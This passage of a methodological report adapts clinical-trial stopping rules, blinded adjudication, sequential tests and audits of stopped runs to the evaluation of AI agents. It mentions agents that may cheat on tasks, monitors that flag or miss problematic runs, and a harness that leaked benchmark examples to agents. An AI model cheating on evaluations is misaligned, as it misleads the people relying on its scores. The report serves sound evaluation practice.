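Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopping early tends to produce overestimates, but noted that statistical methods can correct them. That seems the most useful position for evaluators. A team that stops a test early because a new prompt is far ahead can reasonably adopt the prompt, but should expect its lead to shrink in later tests.

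### Who sees the interim results

Large trials usually rely on an independent data monitoring committee to examine the results as they accumulate and recommend whether to continue. DeMets and Lan stress that a boundary is a guide for this committee, not an automatic decision. The committee also considers whether the two groups were comparable at the start, whether patients took their treatment and whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

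The committee also lets everyone else work without seeing the interim results. Pocock advised some secrecy, warning that these results can seriously affect how doctors in a trial behave, especially when a difference is interesting but not yet significant.

An evaluator could copy this by letting one person outside the development team see the scores and tell the others only whether to continue. Secrecy matters less when scoring is fully automatic and the rule for voiding runs is fixed.

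### Who judges what happened

An endpoint adjudication committee decides what happened to individual patients, for example whether a stroke caused a patient's symptoms. A doctor at the hospital gives a verdict first. The hospital then sends scans and notes to the committee's experts, who don't know which treatment the patient received, and the trial normally uses the committee's verdict.

Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) examined whether trial results change when a central committee judges outcomes instead of local assessors. It covered 47 trials with 275,078 patients, in which both local assessors and a committee judged the same subjective outcome. For each trial, the researchers calculated one odds ratio for the treatment's effect from each set of judgments, then divided one by the other. A ratio below 1 would mean that local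 assessors made the new treatment look better than the committee did.

| Trials | Number | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47 | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.04 |
| Local assessors did not know the treatment | 35 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Local assessors knew it; committee judged events found independently of them | 2 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.12 |
| Local assessors knew it; committee judged the events they had identified | 10 | 1.11 | 0.96 to 1.27 |

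On average, the committees made no difference. The three subgroups differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but neither subgroup with unblinded assessors gives a clear result on its own. A committee that sees only the events local assessors identify cannot find events the assessors missed.

Other research suggests that unblinded assessors can distort results more. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* cites reviews of trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors, in which the unblinded assessors overstated treatment effects by 27% to 36%. However, a study that compared different trials with each other found no clear exaggeration. Cochrane's average may look reassuring mainly because local assessors were blinded in three quarters of its trials.

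Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, explain that a trial's result can stay the same despite many misjudged outcomes if the errors are unrelated to the treatment, because such errors affect both groups about equally. In a simulated trial of 5,000 patients, about 65% of events had to be misjudged at random before the conclusion changed. When the errors favoured one treatment, misjudging about 2% to 6% of patients was enough to change it.

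Errors that favour one agent likewise distort comparisons between agents the most. Hiding the agent's identity is therefore likely to improve a comparison more than adding a second reviewer who knows it. Errors that shift every agent's results in the same direction distort an agent's own success rate more than they distort a comparison.

Godolphin and colleagues also found that agreement depended on the question and the evidence. Committees and local doctors agreed on about 90% of strokes, but on only 54% of judgments about whether a treatment had caused a serious medical problem. In a trial that rated patients' disability, agreement was 63% when the committee listened to phone recordings and 87% when it watched video.

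Committees cost between about £2,700 and £136,000 per trial, or roughly £2,300 for each verdict they corrected. Godolphin and colleagues conclude that blinded stroke trials may not need these committees. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with a sound automatic test could reserve human review for outcomes that involve judgment, such as whether an agent cheated.

### Treating runs like patients

Shi and colleagues note that earlier work on making benchmarks more efficient mostly reduced the number of tasks. EarlyEval instead shortens individual runs. An evaluator can do both, but errors in judging individual runs carry over into the overall result. If a classifier wrongly passes 5% of an agent's failed runs, even a perfect rule for ending the series of runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of the agent's success rate.

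Sequential tests can sometimes work inside a single run. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to the scores that a checking program gives an agent after each step. The test limits how often runs that would have succeeded are flagged. Because its data points are the steps of one run, its guarantee concerns that run's outcome, not the agent's success rate.

The standard tests assume that each result in a series of runs is independent of the others. Five attempts at each of 20 tasks are therefore not equivalent to 100 runs on different tasks, because if a task is easy, most attempts at it will succeed. It is safer to treat each task as one observation and use the agent's average result on it.

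*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies stopping rules for tests of language models, requires evaluators to present the questions in random order. If a benchmark lists its easiest tasks first, an evaluator who stops early will overestimate the agent's performance.

When runs happen in parallel, the short ones finish first, which can skew early results. In K-Bench, longer runs tended to score lower for most models, so the results available after an hour would have looked better than the final ones. Pocock faced a similar delay with tumours, which can take weeks to shrink, and suggested giving every patient a fixed period, such as three months, before including them in an analysis. An evaluator can similarly wait until every run in a batch has finished or hit its limit.

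### Adding runs until the model passes

Suppose a company will use an agent only if it succeeds in more than half of its runs, and the agent's true success rate is 40%. An evaluator gives it randomly chosen tasks, checks the totals after each run and stops as soon as successes outnumber failures. With no limit on the number of runs, the chance that successes eventually outnumber failures is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If the evaluator waits until 20 runs are done before starting these checks, the chance is still 29%. With a single check after 20 runs, it is 13%.

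A sequential test prevents this error. One version works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 1.4 after each success and by 0.6 after each failure, and passes the agent only if the money reaches 20. For an agent that succeeds exactly half the time, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the bet is fair. Someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, stopping there would give them more than 1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

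The false-positive rate is therefore at most 5% for any agent at or below the threshold, no matter how often the evaluator checks. For the 40% agent, it is at most 0.25%. (The square of the money is a fair bet for this agent, since 0.4 × 1.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 1, so the limit is 1/20².)

With 11 successes in 20 runs, the agent would pass the original rule, but the evaluator would have only 0.41 units left. With 15 successes in 19 runs, the evaluator would have 20.2 units and the agent would pass.

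The multipliers come from comparing two possible success rates, 70% and 50%: 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a success and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a failure. The money always equals how many times more likely the results are at a 70% success rate than at 50%. An agent that truly succeeds 70% of the time needs roughly 40 runs on average to pass. One that succeeds 55% of the time will usually lose money and never pass, even though it meets the company's requirement. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand on the smallest margin worth detecting and choose multipliers to suit it.

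An always-valid confidence interval offers the same protection and also gives a range for the agent's true score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval contains the true score 95% of the time only if the evaluator fixed the number of questions in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score, so the evaluator can stop at any point and report the current interval.

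One way to build such a sequence is to bet against every possible success rate at once, spreading each bet evenly over the alternatives. The rates to keep are those against which the money has not reached 20.

| Results | Ordinary 95% interval | Always-valid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 successes in 20 runs | 34% to 74% | 24% to 83% |
| 42 successes in 60 runs | 58% to 80% | just over 50% to 86% |

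The company could approve the agent as soon as the lower end of the always-valid interval passes 50%, which happens here at 42 successes in 60 runs. The interval is wider because it allows the company to stop at any time. An evaluator who can commit to two or three planned looks at the data will usually get a narrower interval from a group boundary such as O'Brien and Fleming's.

### Sequential tests in AI evaluation

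The oldest of these methods is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It resembles the betting test but adds a lower boundary, so the evaluator can also stop and reject the agent. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* says factories used it for quality control during the Second World War. It never became common in clinical trials, possibly because it can run for a very long time when the true effect lies between the two values it compares.

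*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's sequential test to check whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, model or tools. Detecting a 10-point drop with a fixed number of runs takes about 100 runs per scenario, so each check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Wald's formulas show that the sequential test needs fewer runs on average. To distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop, it needs an average of about 54 runs if the true rate is 90% or 80%, and about 80 if the true rate is about 85%.

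Bhardwaj adds a third result, "inconclusive", for a series with too few runs to decide. Unlike a void verdict, it leaves every run valid and counted. It also lets an evaluator with a limited budget stop without claiming a decision that the runs don't support.

Sequential tests are especially useful when software repeatedly changes an agent and tests each new version. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a simulation of this process for robots, in which the software accepted a new version as soon as an ordinary test against the old one gave a significant result. It accepted useless changes 16.1% of the time, about three times the intended rate and close to Pocock's figure for five to ten looks.

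*PACE* (2026) uses bets to avoid this. It gives the old and new versions the same tasks and ignores those that both solve or both fail. On each remaining task, it bets that the new version was the one that succeeded. Staking 40% of the money each time would multiply it by 1.4 after a win and 0.6 after a loss, as in the earlier example. With a 5% error rate, PACE accepts the change once the money reaches 20, and rejects it if the budget for runs runs out first.

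The 5% applies to each change separately, so software that tries 100 useless changes could still accept up to five on average. Reusing the same tasks is another problem because, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* points out, a test set becomes development data once its scores guide later changes. A sequential test does not correct for this, so the evaluator needs fresh tasks for the final score.

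Robotics researchers have measured how many trials early stopping saves. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential comparisons of two robot policies needed 25% to 35% fewer trials than a planned total of 2,000. Giving partial credit for progress saved more trials than recording only success or failure. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a test that needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods.

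Savings can be larger when an evaluator only needs a rough score. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to saved results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping once the 95% interval had narrowed to 2.5 points either way saved 80% of the cost. But their data covered 31 benchmarks, and agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, an ordinary interval that narrow needs roughly 1,540 independent runs. SWE-bench Verified has about a third that many tasks, so an evaluator who wants that precision could not stop early.

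Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many models, to keep the study simple. Their 206 models form 21,115 pairs. If all the models were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still show differences in about 1,000 of those pairs, even with a perfect correction for repeated looks.

Some newer methods choose the next question to make its result as informative as possible. According to *CELEUS* (2026), the intervals from such methods are generally no longer valid if the evaluator keeps checking them and decides when to stop based on them. *CELEUS* combines selected questions and predictions from other models with always-valid intervals, which stay valid under repeated checking.

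*Knowing When to Stop* takes a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior belief about the model's score and updates it after each result. The updated belief depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped, so the method is convenient for estimating a score to a chosen precision. But it doesn't by itself limit false positives. If an evaluator initially treats all success rates as equally likely and stops once the agent's rate is 95% likely to be above 50%, an agent whose true rate is exactly 50% will eventually pass.

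## How can evaluators check and report their own stopping rules?

An evaluator can check a stopping rule by letting a random sample of the stopped runs continue, then comparing their final results with the verdicts already recorded. Continuing a few dozen runs will reveal a rule that badly distorts the score, but not one that shifts it by a point or two.

### Letting some stopped runs continue

The harness has to choose which runs to check at the moment the rule would stop them, because it may delete the agent's files soon afterwards. When the rule would end a run, the harness records the verdict and then makes a random draw. One time in five, say, the run continues to its normal end and gets a normal score, and the agent sees no sign that the rule was triggered. If people stop runs by hand, they should enter their verdict before the draw, so that they can't take more care over the runs that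 someone will check.

Suppose an evaluator makes 500 runs, the rule stops 150 of them, and 30 of those continue. Two recorded failures turn out to be successes, and one recorded success turns out to be a failure. The estimated correction to the score is

correction = (M/N) × (F − G)/m.

N is the total number of runs, M is the number stopped, and m is the number continued. F and G are the numbers of false failures and false successes among the continued runs. In the example, the correction is 150/500 × (2 − 1)/30 = 0.01, so the score rises by 1 percentage point. The other 350 runs need no correction because the benchmark scored them normally.

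The standard error, which measures how much the correction would vary from one random sample to another, is

standard error = (M/N) × √(v/m), where v = (F + G)/m − ((F − G)/m)².

With these numbers, v is about 0.099 and the standard error is about 1.7 points. The true correction could plausibly be anywhere from −2.4 to +4.4 points, so the audit doesn't show whether the rule made the score too high or too low. Applying the correction would mostly add noise to the score, so it is better to publish the original score with the correction and its standard error beside it.

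A large bias would be easy to detect. If nine of the 30 continued runs were false failures and none were false successes, the correction would be 9 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

Small biases are much harder to find. At the recommended threshold, EarlyEval gave the wrong verdict on about 5% of the SWE-bench Verified runs it stopped. With that error rate, an audit of 30 stopped runs would have about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors. Even if the audit found none, the error rate among the stopped runs could still be nearly 10%, which could shift the score by almost 3 points if all the errors went the same way. To cut the standard error to half a point, the evaluator in the example would have to continue more than 100 of the 150 stopped runs.

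A team that tests its agent often can combine its audits. Thirty audits with 30 continued runs each would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because the rule is likely to misjudge the same tasks each time. The combined figure is also an average across versions of the agent, so it could hide a larger bias against the newest one. Comparing two agents is harder, because the difference between their corrections would have a standard error of about 2.4 points if each had an audit like the one in the example.

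The sample has to include both runs recorded as successes and runs recorded as failures. An evaluator who continued only the failures could find errors that lowered the score but would miss errors that raised it.

This correction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few true results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, suggests the method for making model judges more reliable. It also suits stopping rules, because the verdict on a stopped run is a prediction too.

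Auditing a step limit means continuing the stopped runs under a higher limit, which some of them will also reach. Suppose 30 runs that hit the limit get four times as many steps, and 6 succeed, 9 fail and 15 are still going. For this sample, the audit narrows the possible range of q, the share that would eventually succeed, from 0–100% to 20–70%, which is still wide.

Evaluators can't find faults in a benchmark's scoring by letting runs continue, because the audit uses the normal score as the truth. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, because those requests were impossible to fulfil and the benchmark checked only that the database had not changed. If a stopping rule had ended those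 runs as failures, an audit would have counted the verdicts as mistakes.

### A protocol for stopped runs

Before the first scored run, the evaluator should write down every limit and threshold, who may stop a run by hand and what makes a run void. An evaluator who sets these rules after seeing the scores can favour a particular system, even unintentionally. The network recommends preregistration, in which a team reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of its report before preparing the model for testing.

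The evaluator should also choose the thresholds on tasks that don't count toward the final score. Choosing them on the scored runs, as Shi and colleagues did for EarlyEval, can make a rule look better than it is. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final score.

The record of each run should give the reason it ended separately from its verdict. "Failure" alone could mean that the agent submitted a wrong answer, that it ran out of time, or that an operator stopped it because it looked hopeless. A reader who has both the reason and the verdict can recalculate the score under a different rule. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns that when time limits interrupt runs, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large difference in accuracy.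 If software stopped the run because of a prediction, the record should also include the step at which it stopped and the estimated chance of success.

Reviewers should not see the model's name or the automatic score, since either could sway their verdicts. The evaluator can mix the flagged runs with a random sample of unflagged ones. Reviewers then can't assume that every run has a problem, and their verdicts on the unflagged runs show how often the monitor misses a problem.

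Random selection matters because people usually look for problems where they expect them. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading runs that hit a token limit, came close to a step limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. The network tells evaluators to read failed runs and odd-looking output in particular, but reading only those would mostly uncover faults that lowered scores. METR acknowledged this bias in its own search for problematic tasks.

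Evaluators should apply the same rules to every system, but this matters more for scoring than for run limits. The network says that scoring must be the same for all models, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. By that reasoning, an evaluator could give one model more tokens than another and report both budgets, but could not count unfinished runs as failures for one model and exclude them for another.

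The same goes for human baselines. Suppose ten experts attempt a task, and four solve it, two submit wrong answers and four give up. Their success rate is 40% if giving up counts as failure and 67% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. An agent that solves the task half the time would beat the experts only if giving up counts as failure.

The evaluator should publish how many runs of each system it voided, how many it repeated, and why, as Liu and colleagues did for Accelerate Bench. Without these counts, readers can't tell whether the evaluator looked harder for reasons to void a run when it had failed. Such reasons are easy to find. On three of the benchmarks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. If an agent had 50 successes and 50 failures, voiding 40% of the failures would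 raise its score from 50% to 62.5%. The evaluator should therefore also report how many of the voided runs had passed.

The evaluator should report the score under each defensible ruling, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing the list of rulings beforehand prevents arguments about which ones to include. Three kinds of disputed run with two possible rulings each give eight scores. Publishing the main score with the highest and lowest of the eight is usually enough, as long as readers can calculate the others from the data.

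### What existing standards require

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers the design, scoring and reporting of agent benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how companies report tests of whether their models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The table compares the protocol with these two documents and the government evaluators' guidance.

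| Practice | Zhu and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed before the runs | Not covered | State whether score thresholds came before or after the test | Preregister the evaluation |
| Reason each run ended | Not covered | Not covered | Keep full logs; no separate record of the reason |
| Reviewers who don't know the model | Not covered | State whether grading was blinded | Not covered |
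| Same rules for all systems and people | Compare with baselines; nothing on matching rules | Report differences between the human and AI tests | Same scoring for all models |
| Counts of void and repeated runs | Not covered | Not covered | Document problems and decide whether to rerun; no counts |
| Results under each ruling | Measure the effect of known flaws | Report results under other test conditions | Not covered |

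None of the three requires evaluators to say how many runs they stopped early or left out. A report that met all 28 of STREAM's criteria would give the token limit but not how many runs reached it. It would also give the number of runs behind each score, but a reader who saw "10 runs" could not tell whether the evaluator had done 14 and discarded four.

STREAM is strongest on human judgment. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report how many people graded each answer, how they settled disagreements and how often they agreed. One of their examples describes experts regrading a random 10% of the answers that software had graded, which is similar to the audit of stopped runs. Another reports that graders excluded 7% of answers because they couldn't agree. A report could give the percentage of void runs in the same way, with one more sentence.

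Two items in the checklist come close to stopping rules. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting interruptions in outside services and ending the evaluation when they occur, so that users know about them. This would be impractical for a long evaluation like Accelerate Bench, where such interruptions were common. Repeating the affected runs under a rule written beforehand would work better. They also mark down SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, for fixed time limits in its tests, because a slow computer could change the result. That reasoning applies equally to time limits on the agent.

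Zhu and colleagues also recommend using a sample to estimate the effect of flaws that an evaluator can't practically remove, which is a good argument for auditing stopped runs. But a recommendation alone may not change much. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all of their reporting criteria, and 80% were published with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs many agents in a shared harness and publishes the logs and costs, so outsiders can investigate how runs ended even if no summary gives the counts. The researchers also disclose that they left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000. However, their main paper does not set out a rule for void runs, and counting them from logs that contain 2.5 billion tokens would take a reader a lot of work.

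Published logs help in checking a stopping rule only if the analyst keeps the runs that ended badly, including empty and incomplete runs. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before looking for cases in which a model refused to do the task, but they say that whether to remove them depends on the goals of the analysis.

The government evaluators' guidance formally excludes agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist and a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agent systems as well as language models and was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

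### What the checks cost

Continuing a fifth of the stopped runs costs about a fifth of what stopping them saved. One pass over SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5 costs $760, and EarlyEval saves about 30% of the tokens, or roughly $230. An audit of that size would cost about $46. That seems worth paying for a team that uses the rule for dozens of passes, but a team that plans only one or two would do better to let every run finish.

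Evaluators can save compute by concentrating audits where the risk is higher. A new model family or harness needs a larger sample than a small change to a prompt. Evaluators can also continue a larger share of the runs that barely crossed the threshold, where errors are more likely. They must then weight each continued run by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a run with a one-in-ten chance gets five times the weight of a run with a one-in-two chance.

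Most of the protocol costs little because the harness can record reasons and counts automatically, but human review costs more. An evaluator on a limited budget could cut some second opinions before cutting blinding, since hiding a model's name is cheap.

### When the rules don't fit

Rules written beforehand will handle some cases badly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one harness for τ-bench's airline tasks was found, after the runs had been paid for, to have been giving agents examples from the benchmark itself. A strict rule that every completed run counts would have kept those scores. The paper excludes the harness from its analysis and explains why. The exclusion applied to every model, so it could not favour one model over another within that harness.

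A procedure for exceptions can allow this kind of decision without letting evaluators rescue individual runs:

1. Whoever notices the problem describes it in writing, without giving the scores or naming the models, and marks the affected runs as undecided.
2. Someone who has not seen the results writes a rule for all cases of that kind. "Void any run in which the agent could read the answers" is acceptable, but "void run 212" is not.
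3. The evaluator searches every system's runs for the same problem, including runs that passed, and applies the new rule to all of them.
4. The report gives the date of the exception, the reason for it, the number of runs it changed and the scores with and without it.

An operator who sees an agent about to do real damage should stop the run at once, without waiting for this procedure, and leave the verdict for later. That way, the person who had to act quickly doesn't have to decide the score.

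Exceptions can still introduce bias, because people are more likely to notice a problem when a result surprises them. Searching all the runs reduces this bias but can't correct for problems that nobody noticed. If the exceptions change which system comes first, the evaluator should fix the rule and repeat the affected tasks for every system before publishing a ranking.
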